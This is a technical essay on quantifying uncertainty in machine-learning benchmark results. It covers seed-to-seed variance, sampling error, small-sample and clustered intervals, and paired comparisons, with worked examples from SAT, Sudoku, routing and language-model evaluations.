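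### The 3-SAT checkpoints

The estimator needs the outcome of every run on every instance, but many papers report only a mean and a standard deviation. Readers can still calculate an upper bound from the average solve rate p. For a given p, the sum Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/N² is largest when all instances are equally hard, and it then equals p(1 − p)/N. If checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected variance between them cannot exceed this bound. The bound is often loose. For the 64-epoch image classifiers, it was about 2.5 times the observed variance because nearly all the networks classified the same images correctly.

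Here is the square root of the bound for Phua and colleagues' main test set, the 200 formulas from instance seed 42:

| Mask and protocol | Mean solve rate | Observed spread | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, history kept | 16.5% | 11.2 points | 2.6 points |
| SSA, history kept | 28.9% | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Causal, history discarded | 4.8% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| SSA, history discarded | 93.4% | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

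With the history kept, the causal checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, more than four times the 2.6 points that testing on a finite set of formulas can explain at most. Removing that maximum still leaves a true standard deviation of √(11.2² − 2.6²), or 10.9 points. A standard deviation of 11.2 also means that at least two of the five scores are 20 or more points apart. Some runs of this recipe therefore learned a much better search procedure than others, and a larger test set would barely narrow the spread. The spread was just as wide when Phua and colleagues ran the same checkpoints on three other sets of formulas, which a later section covers.

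The spread for SSA with the history kept is smaller than the bound, so it gives no evidence of real differences between the checkpoints. A value can fall below the bound because some formulas are easier than others, which lowers the expected spread, and because a standard deviation from five runs is imprecise. Given that imprecision, the checkpoints could still differ. If scores follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 1.9 from five runs is compatible with a long-run value as high as about 5.5 points. The causal checkpoints therefore certainly differ, while the SSA checkpoints may or may not.

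With the history discarded, SSA's spread of 2.3 points is slightly above its bound, but five equally good checkpoints could produce a spread that large by chance up to about one time in seven. The causal spread is 1.2 points because all five checkpoints have collapsed to almost the same low score, about what the search achieves with random guesses, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The small spread therefore doesn't mean that causal training has become reliable.

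Differences between checkpoints also depend on the amount of training data. Phua and colleagues trained causal transformers on single search states, which gave them no history to learn from. With 5,000 examples, five checkpoints solved 69.3 ± 18.1 percent of formulas, a spread well above the bound of 3.3 points. With 100,000 examples, three checkpoints solved 93.0 ± 2.0 percent, a spread close to the bound of 1.8 points. This resembles Jordan's result for image classifiers, where training for 64 epochs instead of 4 removed most of the real differences. Three checkpoints are too few to estimate the remaining differences precisely.

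### Sudoku, with 422,786 test puzzles

A larger test set makes real differences between checkpoints easier to see. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) studies a solver that repeatedly applies one small network to an internal state until the state settles. The paper changes the training of an existing solver of this kind in two ways, starting each attempt from a random state and adding a little noise at every step. Over five training seeds, the existing method solved 84.33 ± 0.59 percent of very hard Sudoku puzzles and the new one solved 86.18 ± 0.44 percent.

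These averages match those Huang and colleagues report elsewhere for their full benchmark of 422,786 test puzzles. With so many puzzles, the bound is less than 0.06 points for either recipe. About 99 percent of the variance between seeds is therefore real, even though the spread looks small beside those of the 3-SAT transformers. In absolute terms, the true standard deviation is more than ten times that of Jordan's 64-epoch classifiers. A researcher would learn almost nothing more about either recipe by adding test puzzles, but would learn more from another training run.

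The seed test also helps interpret the paper's other results. Huang and colleagues tried nine settings for the size of the random starting state, with one run each, and accuracy ranged from 86.03 to 87.30 percent. They caution that they have no variance estimates for this comparison. Nine runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of 0.44 would on average span about 1.3 points, so seeds alone could explain the entire range. The case for using some randomness is stronger, because the run with a fixed starting state reached 84.06 percent, about two points below the worst of the nine.

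### Runs that fail to train

Sometimes scores vary between seeds because some runs fail to learn the task at all. Phua and colleagues saw this when they moved to harder formulas with 75 variables. They chose the ratio of clauses to variables at which about half of random formulas have no solution and solvers typically take longest, then tested only on formulas that have a solution. They trained eight seeds per mask and kept the history at test time. The SSA checkpoints scored similarly, while "a non-trivial fraction" of the causal runs failed to train productively. They suggest that a rule that depends on the history becomes harder to learn reliably as histories get longer.

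For formulas of this size they give solve rates of 11.4 ± 1.4 percent for SSA and 6.4 ± 4.7 percent for the causal mask. The second pair of numbers could describe very different recipes. Here are two invented sets of eight runs that both give 6.4 ± 4.7:

- Five runs solve 9.8 percent of formulas and three solve 0.7 percent.
- Seven runs solve 4.7 percent and one solves 18.0 percent.

The first recipe usually comes close to SSA but often fails. The second is usually weak, though one run did well by chance. No run in either set scores near the mean of 6.4 percent, so the mean doesn't represent a typical run. When results form two peaks like this, a paper should report every run's score, or at least the number of failures and the average of the remaining runs.

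When Phua and colleagues removed the auxiliary tokens from the causal model, it solved 8.2 ± 10.6 percent of the 50-variable formulas. A standard deviation larger than the mean is a warning sign, since a solve rate one deviation below the mean would be negative. In another test, the causal checkpoints had a perfect oracle, a program that always correctly reports whether the current partial assignment can still lead to a solution. They solved 46.3 ± 38.0 percent of the formulas, while all the SSA checkpoints solved every one. With five checkpoints, a deviation of 38 implies that the best and worst were at least 69 points apart. This gap must come from how well the checkpoints choose variables and values, because the oracle removes mistakes about when to backtrack.

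A single failed run can also distort a comparison. Phua and colleagues tested an intermediate mask that shows the network the formula and only the most recent part of the history. In one set of runs, it solved 28.2 percent of formulas, 0.7 points behind SSA. In another set, it trailed by 17.9 points on average, with an interval from 8.3 to 35.0. They attribute the mask's high variance to unstable training on one seed.

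Language models can fail in this way too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training recipes, while building five more training data sets. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The three checkpoints scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between data sets or recipes that they had been trying to explain.

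Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that this training noise is roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points for a test of that size. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds is about two and a half times as large. Both ratios are rough because they rest on three runs, one of which accounts for most of the spread.

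That one run scored 35.6 percent on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. It also left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. In one comparison on the logic questions, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model answered "unknown" where it had previously answered "true". Such a shift in a default answer causes errors on many questions together, which breaks the independence that held for Jordan's image classifiers. Other properties did not change with the seed, and all three checkpoints did essentially all their reasoning in Greek.

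Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the low score as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, so occasional failure is plausible but its rate is practically unknown. Even five runs may include no failures. This happens 59 percent of the time if a tenth of runs fail, and 13 percent of the time if a third fail.

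Whether to count failed runs depends on the claim. A claim about what happens when someone trains the recipe once should include them in the average. Someone who only needs a good checkpoint can detect a failure on validation data and train again, which takes 1/(1 − f) runs on average if a share f of runs fail. With three failures in eight, that is 1.6 training runs per usable checkpoint. Dropping runs because of their test scores makes an unreliable recipe look better than it is, so a researcher who leaves failed runs out should set the exclusion rule beforehand, apply it to every method, and report how many runs it removed.

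### Varying more than the seed

Repeated experiments can differ in more than their starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source at a time over 200 training runs, holding the others fixed. They also repeated the search for hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, chosen before training.

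Resampling the data caused the most variation. New starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as a new data order or an independent hyperparameter search, although researchers seldom repeat the search. However, each resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples. Much of the resulting variation was instance variance, since a simple calculation from the size of the test set accounted for most of it.

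Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomizing as many of these choices as possible at once. It may seem odd that adding variation should make an average more precise. The reason is that any choice which all the runs share pushes all their scores in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove a shared push. Let V be the variance of a single score when everything varies, and ρ the share of V that comes from choices held fixed across S runs. Then

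Var(average) = V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/S]

Suppose a single score has a standard deviation of 2 points and half of its variance comes from choices shared by all runs. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 1.5 points, and averaging a hundred runs only reduces it to 1.4. If the runs shared nothing, the standard error for five runs would be 0.9. The instance term V_instance/N is one example of shared variance.

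In the experiments, averaging runs that varied only the starting weights was never better than averaging two fully independent repetitions of the whole process, however many runs were used. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was as good as 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task, and took no more computing than varying the weights alone. A hundred runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own hyperparameter search.

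Phua and colleagues' five training seeds appear to share the same solver records and hyperparameters. The ± in their results therefore doesn't show how much the solve rates would change with new training records or newly tuned settings. The SSA checkpoints could have similar scores, yet all score a few points higher or lower if trained on a different draw of formulas. Sharing some choices can help when comparing two methods, because the effects of those choices partly cancel.

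When retraining takes too much compute, a researcher can save the network several times near the end of one run and measure how much the score moves between saves. This probably understates the variation between runs, because the saves share nearly all of their training. In Jordan's experiments with altered weights, the later in training the weights were altered, the less the two networks ended up disagreeing. A researcher also can't learn from these saves how often other runs fail. For example, the first Greek run finished at 76.2 percent, and nobody could have predicted from its saves that the next seed would score 68.7.

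## How much a score moves when the test instances change

The sampling error measures how far one checkpoint's score would typically move on another test set of the same size. The spread between training seeds does not include this variation. One test set is usually enough to estimate the sampling error.

### The sampling error of a solve rate

Suppose a checkpoint solves a share p of all the instances a generator could produce. Its outcome on one random instance is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The outcome has mean p, and its variance is

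p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The solve rate is the average of n independent outcomes, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Hence

sampling error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they use the observed solve rate instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language-model benchmarks, treating the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. The expression given earlier as an upper bound on the spread between equally good checkpoints on one test set is used here for the spread of one checkpoint's scores across many test sets.

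For a checkpoint that solves 85 percent of instances, the formula gives these values:

| Test instances | Sampling error | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.36 points | ±0.70 points |
| 422,786 | 0.055 points | ±0.11 points |

Cutting the standard error of a solve rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many instances. With 1,000 instances, the error is largest at a solve rate of 50 percent, where it is 1.6 percentage points, and it falls to 0.3 points at 99 percent.

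### Sudoku puzzles and mazes

Two sizes in that table belong to real benchmarks: Sudoku-Extreme, the large puzzle set from the previous section, and Maze-Hard, with 1,000 test mazes. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, trained several solvers three times each and tested them on both. One was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small network that refines its answer over many passes. Another was EqR, the equilibrium solver that Huang and colleagues built. The last column below applies the formula to the full test sets:

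| Solver and benchmark | Solve rate | Standard deviation over training seeds | Sampling error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, Sudoku | 86.0% | 0.6 points | 0.05 points |
| TRM, mazes | 91.6% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| EqR, mazes | 87.4% | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |

The spread between TRM's training seeds is about eleven times the sampling error on Sudoku, but only about a third of it on mazes. The ratio also depends on the solver, since EqR's spread between seeds was larger than the sampling error on the same mazes. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the difference between TRM's Sudoku and maze ratios is too large for that to matter much.

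Reporting only the seed spread would make TRM's maze score look much more precise than it is. Dividing the seed spread of 0.3 points by √3 gives a standard error of 0.17 points for the average of the three runs. The error from the choice of mazes is between 0.5 and 0.9 points, depending on how often the three checkpoints fail on the same mazes.

The opposite mistake is to report only the sampling error on a very large test set. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM solves 71.94 percent of the same Sudoku puzzles, with a 95 percent interval from 71.80 to 72.08. Shi and colleagues' average of 86.0 percent is 14 points higher. The difference is probably due to architecture, because Freinschlag and colleagues mention a TRM variant that reached 87.4 percent but works only on one grid size. Their interval correctly describes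 how one trained network would do on other puzzles of the same kind, but it does not cover another version of the network, or even another training run of the same version.

### Optimality gaps in routing

Many routing papers measure solution quality instead of counting successes. The optimality gap is the percentage by which a solver's route is longer than a reference route, usually one from a strong conventional solver. The sampling error of the average gap over n test instances is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual gaps.

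A reader can calculate the sampling error of a solve rate from the rate and the number of instances. For an average gap, the reader also needs s, the standard deviation of the gap across instances, which can differ greatly between solvers with the same average. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested nine published networks on sets of 10,000 delivery problems with 100 customers each. With the vehicle capacity that the networks had trained on, the average gaps ranged from 3.25 to 7.85 percent. The paper does not report s, but if it were 5 percentage points, the sampling error would be 0.05 points, small enough to separate the two best networks, which had gaps of 3.25 and 3.66 percent.

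With fewer instances, a few bad routes can determine the average. Suppose a solver has a gap of 1 percent on 99 percent of instances and 50 percent on the rest. Its true average gap is 1.49 percent. A test set of 128 instances contains none of the bad cases about 28 percent of the time. The average gap is then exactly 1 percent, and s is zero, so the estimated sampling error is also zero. Each bad case in the test set raises the average by 0.38 percentage points. Reporting the standard deviation, the median and the largest gaps along with the average can guard against this.

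The solve-rate formula can't replace s/√n here. For scores between 0 and 1, p(1 − p) is at least as large as the true variance, so the error bar comes out too wide. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the formula to partial-credit scores. A gap has no upper limit, so for gaps the formula isn't guaranteed to overestimate the error.

### Small test sets

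The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this interval for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They argue that with fewer than a few hundred examples, it usually understates the uncertainty by a lot, and they recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods.

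Part of the problem comes from substituting the observed solve rate for p. A checkpoint that solves 95 percent of all instances has a 36 percent chance of solving every instance in a test set of 20. The observed rate is then 100 percent, so the estimated sampling error is zero and the interval has no width. Across all possible test sets of this size, the interval contains the true rate only 64 percent of the time.

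The Wilson interval is a standard frequentist alternative. It includes every value of p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 sampling errors, with the error calculated from that p instead of from p̂. With z = 1.96, its endpoints are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In the example with 20 instances, the interval contains the true rate 92 percent of the time. A common Bayesian alternative starts by treating all values of p as equally likely and then updates on the results.

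Freinschlag and colleagues use Wilson intervals throughout. Their network, trained only on 9×9 Sudoku, solved none of 42 puzzles on a 25×25 grid. The usual interval for that result would be 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval is 0 to 8.4 percent and the Bayesian method gives an upper limit of about 8.2. They also report that a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved 21.67 percent of 9×9 puzzles, which matches 13 successes in 60 attempts. Their interval for that score is 13.1 to 33.6 percent, and the usual interval would be 11.2 to 32.1.

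No interval corrects for how a researcher picked the instances. The 42 large puzzles came from a collection of 100, of which a conventional solver called Z3 had solved only 42. If these are the same 42, the upper limit of 8.4 percent applies only to puzzles that Z3 can solve. Sampling hardly matters for 4×4 Sudoku, because the test set covers all 288 completed grids. Other 4×4 puzzles could differ only in which cells are blank.

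### Instances from the same source

The formula also requires independent instances, so it fails when they come in families, such as encodings of the same circuit at several sizes.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For every instance, subtract the average score from its own score. Add up these deviations within each group, or cluster, and square each total. Then

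clustered standard error ≈ √[ Σ (cluster total)² ] / n

When instances in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When they rise and fall together, the totals are large. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three language benchmarks. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would produce the same clustered error:

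| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |

DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each arithmetic problem in ten languages. Correcting for this grouping triples DROP's standard error but increases RACE-H's by only a tenth, so the size of the correction is hard to guess from a benchmark's layout.

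For clusters of equal size m, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose a researcher creates 1,000 test formulas by making 20 variations of each of 50 originals, and r is 0.3. The variance is then 6.7 times as large as it would be for independent formulas. At a solve rate of 85 percent, the sampling error rises from 1.1 points to 2.9, so the 1,000 formulas give about as much precision as 150 independent ones. More variations of the same originals would barely help. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few clusters, so even with them, ten originals would be too few to describe a wide class of problems.

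### Reordered and relabelled copies

In an extreme case, many solvers treat two instances differently even though they are essentially the same problem. For example, renaming the digits of a Sudoku or rotating its grid produces a puzzle that looks new, but anyone who has solved the original can write down the solution by making the same change.

Shi and colleagues use this to improve TRM without retraining it. When the network fails on a puzzle, their program rewrites the puzzle in an equivalent form, runs the network again and translates the answer back. In one test with a single trained network and a program that checked its answers, adding rewritten puzzles raised the solve rate from 87.85 to 98.83 percent. The comparison is not entirely even, because the rewritten puzzles took three times as much computing, and TRM also reached 98.2 percent on the original puzzles when it ran for much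 longer. Still, whether TRM solves a puzzle with a given amount of computing clearly depends partly on how the puzzle is written.

Conventional solvers are sensitive to the order of their input too. Shuffling the clauses of a formula or the constraints of an integer program doesn't change the solutions, but a solver that breaks ties by position may then branch on a different variable, and one early choice can greatly change the running time. Under a time limit, a solver may solve the original instance but not the reordered one. Specialists in mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers, call this performance variability.

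Clause order is therefore another arbitrary choice that affects a score. A researcher can reduce its effect by shuffling each instance's clauses several times and averaging the outcomes. The shuffled copies of an instance still form one cluster, so counting them as separate instances would make the error bar too small.

Some networks remove part of this sensitivity by design. Freinschlag and colleagues built theirs so that renaming the digits cannot change the solution, which makes a renamed puzzle an exact duplicate. A test set of 1,000 puzzles with ten renamed versions of each would contain 10,000 entries, and the simple formula would give a sampling error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Rotating the grid could still change the outcome, because the network uses the position of each cell.

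### Why many optimization papers omit error bars

Where the NeurIPS checklist asks about error bars, three papers on neural solvers from 2025 answer that they report none and give their reasons.

Luo and colleagues write that neural solvers "typically operate deterministically" and that the standard measures are the average cost or gap. Their own solvers are deterministic, since every network builds its route greedily and would produce the same route if run again on the same instance. But determinism removes only inference noise, and an example from Miller shows why sampling error remains. In it, a model answers true-or-false questions at random, and its chance of being right varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. Differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of a single outcome, and randomness in answering contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If the model always gives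 its more likely answer instead, differences between questions contribute the whole 1/4, so the sampling error of the score does not change.

The missing error bars matter little for Luo and colleagues' main result, that networks do far worse when vehicle capacity differs from its training value. POMO's gap, for example, rises from 3.66 to 34.12 percent, which sampling error on 10,000 instances could not explain. Not varying the training seed is a more serious omission, since they tested one published checkpoint of each existing network. On one test set, their own network has a gap of 3.67 percent, compared with 3.48 percent for the best existing network. Retraining either might reverse that order, even if each trained solver is deterministic.

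*Fast T2T* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) justifies the omission by saying that it follows earlier work in reporting average solution quality over 128 or 1,280 instances. Its solver turns random noise into a solution, so determinism can't justify the omission. Averaging over instances reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove it, and 128 instances is a small sample if gaps vary widely. Running the solver several times on each instance would reduce only the inference noise. In Miller's example, four attempts per question halve the variance, and unlimited attempts could remove no more than two-thirds of it.

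In *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints*, Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of error estimates to limited computing and time, and add that averages over instances are common in the field. Those limits are a good reason not to retrain a network many times, but they don't explain the missing sampling error, which can be calculated from the results already averaged. One of their tables does give a mean and standard deviation over the test set. On small graphs from a film database, with solutions limited to 15 nodes, a trained network scored 0.905 ± 0.117 and a greedy algorithm 0.801 ± 0.195. The standard deviations describe how much results differ between graphs. Dividing them by the square root of the number of graphs gives the standard errors, which would be about 0.012 and 0.020 for 100 graphs.

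### Repeated runs and newly generated tasks

A standard deviation over repeated runs can hide how much a score depends on the choice of test items. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on footage from fixed cameras and measured both kinds of variation. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, three times with different inference seeds. On the task of judging whether an event took place, its score had a standard deviation of 0.31 points across runs. The 95 percent interval for the choice of test items was ±7.64 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 3.9.

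Bhat and colleagues used a bootstrap to get that interval. They drew items from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, recalculated the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The method is useful for measures with no simple error formula, but for plain accuracy it gives the same margin as the formula. The model scored 66.44 percent on 1,195 questions about videos, and both methods give ±2.68 points.

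The event task has only 163 items, while the most precise task has 3,276 and a typical margin of ±1.00. Bhat and colleagues conclude that a two-point difference between models is meaningful on the larger task but not on the smaller one, though analyzing paired differences could detect smaller gaps than comparing separate intervals can. They also warn that repeated runs on the same items cannot measure how much the score depends on which items were chosen.

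For object tracking, whole tracks were resampled instead of single frames, because frames from one track are strongly correlated. The video questions may likewise need to be resampled by video. The benchmark has 1,195 questions but only 854 videos, so some questions must share a video, and the ±2.68 could be too small.

A benchmark with a generator allows a more direct check, which is to draw the test set again. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test whether language models know when to act on a request, when to ask a question and when to propose relaxing a constraint. A program generates the tasks, which include scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, and exact solvers determine the right decision. The main test uses three generator seeds with 1,440 tasks each. The table compares the standard deviation of each model's three scores with the sampling error from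 the formula:

| Model | Accuracy on the three sets | Standard deviation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.85, 93.19, 91.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 87.50, 86.18, 88.06 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.71, 83.96, 83.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The formula predicts the variation well even though the tasks come in related groups of six, and the grouping seems to matter little here. GPT-6 Astra got all six decisions right in 65 percent of groups, close to the 63 percent expected if its errors were independent. None of the three sets was easiest for both models, since the third gave GPT-6 Astra its lowest score and Claude 5 Sonnet its highest.

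Three draws are too few to replace the formula. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.80 from three values is compatible with a long-run value anywhere from 0.4 to 5 points. The formula is more precise because it uses all the individual outcomes, but it requires independent instances. New draws can reveal a large violation of that requirement, but only if the generator builds the new tasks from new originals. If every seed reuses the same few templates, the scores will agree closely even if those templates are unrepresentative.

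## Comparing two methods on shared instances and shared seeds

When two solvers attempt the same instances, an easy test set raises both scores, so the difference between them depends less on how easy the set happens to be. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to an exam. If A scores 50 percent this year and B scored 60 percent last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The same 10-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better when both sit the same exam.

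### Differences on the same instance

Suppose checkpoint A solves 60 of 200 instances and checkpoint B solves 72, a gap of 6 percentage points. If they attempted separate test sets, the variances of the two scores add:

SE(unpaired) = √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.36 × 0.64/200) = 4.7 points

The 95 percent interval for the gap then runs from −3.2 to 15.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

Now suppose they attempted the same 200 instances and both solved 50 of them. A alone solved 10, B alone solved 22, and neither solved the other 118. Subtract A's outcome from B's on every instance. The result is 1 on 22 instances, −1 on 10 and 0 on 168. These differences have a mean of 0.06 and a variance of 32/200 − 0.06², or 0.156, so

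SE(paired) = √(0.156/200) = 2.8 points

The interval now runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points and excludes zero, although the two solve rates are the same as before.

The general rule is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

For outcomes of 0 and 1, the covariance is the share of instances that both solve minus the product of the two solve rates. Here it is 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.142. The same two solve rates can go with very different overlaps:

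| Instances both solve | Instances only one solves | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 32 | 2.8 points |
| 22 | 88 | 4.7 points |
| 0 | 132 | 5.7 points |

If the two solvers' successes were independent, they would have about 22 solved instances in common, and pairing would not reduce the error. If they tend to succeed on different instances, the overlap is smaller and the paired error is larger than the unpaired one, so the unpaired formula understates the uncertainty. Readers can't calculate the paired error from two solve rates alone, so a paper should also report the overlap or release the outcomes for each instance.

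McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes of this kind, uses only the instances that exactly one solver gets right. If the solvers are equally good, each of these instances is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 32 tosses split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, which is 5.0 percent. Dividing the gap by its standard error and using the normal distribution gives 3.2 percent instead, so whether this result falls below the usual 5 percent threshold depends on the choice of test.

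*Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) applied McNemar's test to networks trained on puzzles with several correct solutions. The paper's two methods differ in how they choose which solution to train on. MinLoss picks the one closest to the network's current answer, while SelectR trains a second network to pick. On 10,000 Futoshiki puzzles (number grids with inequality signs between some cells), the best SelectR checkpoint solved 76.88 percent and the best MinLoss checkpoint 75.95 percent, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.03. An unpaired calculation from the same solve rates gives a standard error of 0.60 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.12. The published p-value implies that roughly 1,800 puzzles were solved by one network but not the other, about half as many as if the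 networks' successes were independent.

That p-value comes from comparing two checkpoints. Nandwani and colleagues trained each method three times and ran the test on each method's best run on validation data. Reimers and Gurevych showed, by comparing a method with itself, that such a test can't establish that one training method beats another. The three-run averages also favour SelectR, by 1.2 points.

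### The difficulty that two methods don't share

Pairing cancels only the part of an instance's difficulty that affects both methods equally. Let q_A be the share of method A's possible checkpoints that solve a given instance, and let q_B be the same share for method B. Instances then contribute Var(q_B − q_A)/N to the variance of the gap, with Var(q_B − q_A) taken across instances.

In an extreme case, every checkpoint of A solves all of one half of the problem class and none of the other, while B does the reverse. Both methods solve 50 percent of the class overall. A test set of 200 instances that happens to contain 110 from A's half gives A a lead of 10 points. The standard error of the gap is 1/√200, or 7.1 points, and training more checkpoints wouldn't reduce it.

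A lead that lasts throughout training doesn't rule out this kind of luck. Wang imagines two models, A and B, whose training data each accidentally include about half of a benchmark's 100 questions, chosen at random. Each model can answer only the questions it has seen. If B happens to have seen a few more questions than A, its training curve stays above A's, yet B would have no advantage on a new set of questions.

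### How much noise pairing removes in practice

Wang computed paired standard errors for every pair of language models on many benchmarks, using millions of answers to individual questions. Where a model had answered each question several times, he split the error into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from random variation in the model's answers to the same question. For a learned solver, the corresponding sources are the choice of instances and inference randomness.

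For a model with accuracy p, the total paired noise, measured as the variance of the difference on one question, was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of the model's own outcome. The standard error of a gap is therefore about the same as that of a single score, whereas an unpaired analysis would make it √2 times as large. In the example with 200 instances, this rule gives a standard error of 3.2 or 3.4 points, depending on which solver's accuracy is used for p, compared with 2.8 from the exact calculation.

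For two models near 50 percent accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical values:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

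Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing cancels much of the data noise, and averaging reduces the prediction noise that makes up most of what remains. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the paired data error was typically less than half the prediction error. In a comparison of two training runs from a common starting checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks, it was about one-sixth of the prediction error. The gap between the two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after Wang averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

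Whether these findings apply to a learned solver depends on how it works. A deterministic solver has no prediction noise, so all of the paired error comes from the choice of instances. For a solver that samples, extra attempts can reduce the error of a comparison more than the error of a single score. Wang suspects that his results are so regular because language models learn from similar data by similar methods and therefore resemble each other. Two solvers that search in different ways may share fewer hard instances.

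For pairing to work, both methods must also receive each instance in the same form. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, renamed the variables in mathematics problems and gave both versions to the language model LLaDA-8B. With the renamed variables, accuracy rose from 28.5 to 30.2 percent, but the model newly solved 9.8 percent of the problems and newly failed 8.1 percent. If one method had received the original wording and the other the renamed version, these changes would have added noise to the comparison.

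### What pairing on training seeds gains

Researchers often pair training runs too, by subtracting method A's score with seed 42 from method B's score with seed 42, and so on. Suppose the scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B across seeds, and the paired runs have correlation ρ. The standard error of the average difference over S seeds is

SE = √[ (s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B) / S ]

With five seeds and a standard deviation of 2 points for each method, the standard error of the mean difference is 1.3 points if the correlation ρ between paired runs is 0, and 0.6 if ρ is 0.8. If the runs aren't correlated, pairing makes the 95 percent interval about 20 percent wider, because the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side with five paired differences, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five.

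A shared starting checkpoint is the best reason to expect a correlation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times from different seeds. They measured bias as the correlation between how strongly each model linked pronouns to occupations and the proportion of women in those jobs. This score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. They then trained every checkpoint for another 50,000 steps on text with the pronouns randomly swapped, after which scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the original range. Because each retrained model started from a known checkpoint, they could compare the scores before and after for each seed, and the score fell for most seeds.

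Identical initial weights connect two runs less strongly. Jordan's image classifiers diverged after a tiny change to one weight, so two methods may retain little of a common start after long training. It's still easy to use the same initial weights when both methods train the same network, as MinLoss and SelectR do. SelectR also begins with a pretraining phase, which sometimes uses MinLoss, so the two runs could share more than their initial weights. Nandwani and colleagues compare the gains seed by seed.

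If two networks have different architectures, giving them the same seed does not necessarily make their runs correlated. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a generator produces, but networks with different layers use those numbers for different weights. A run of one network with seed 42 may then have no more in common with the other network's run with seed 42 than with its run with seed 123.

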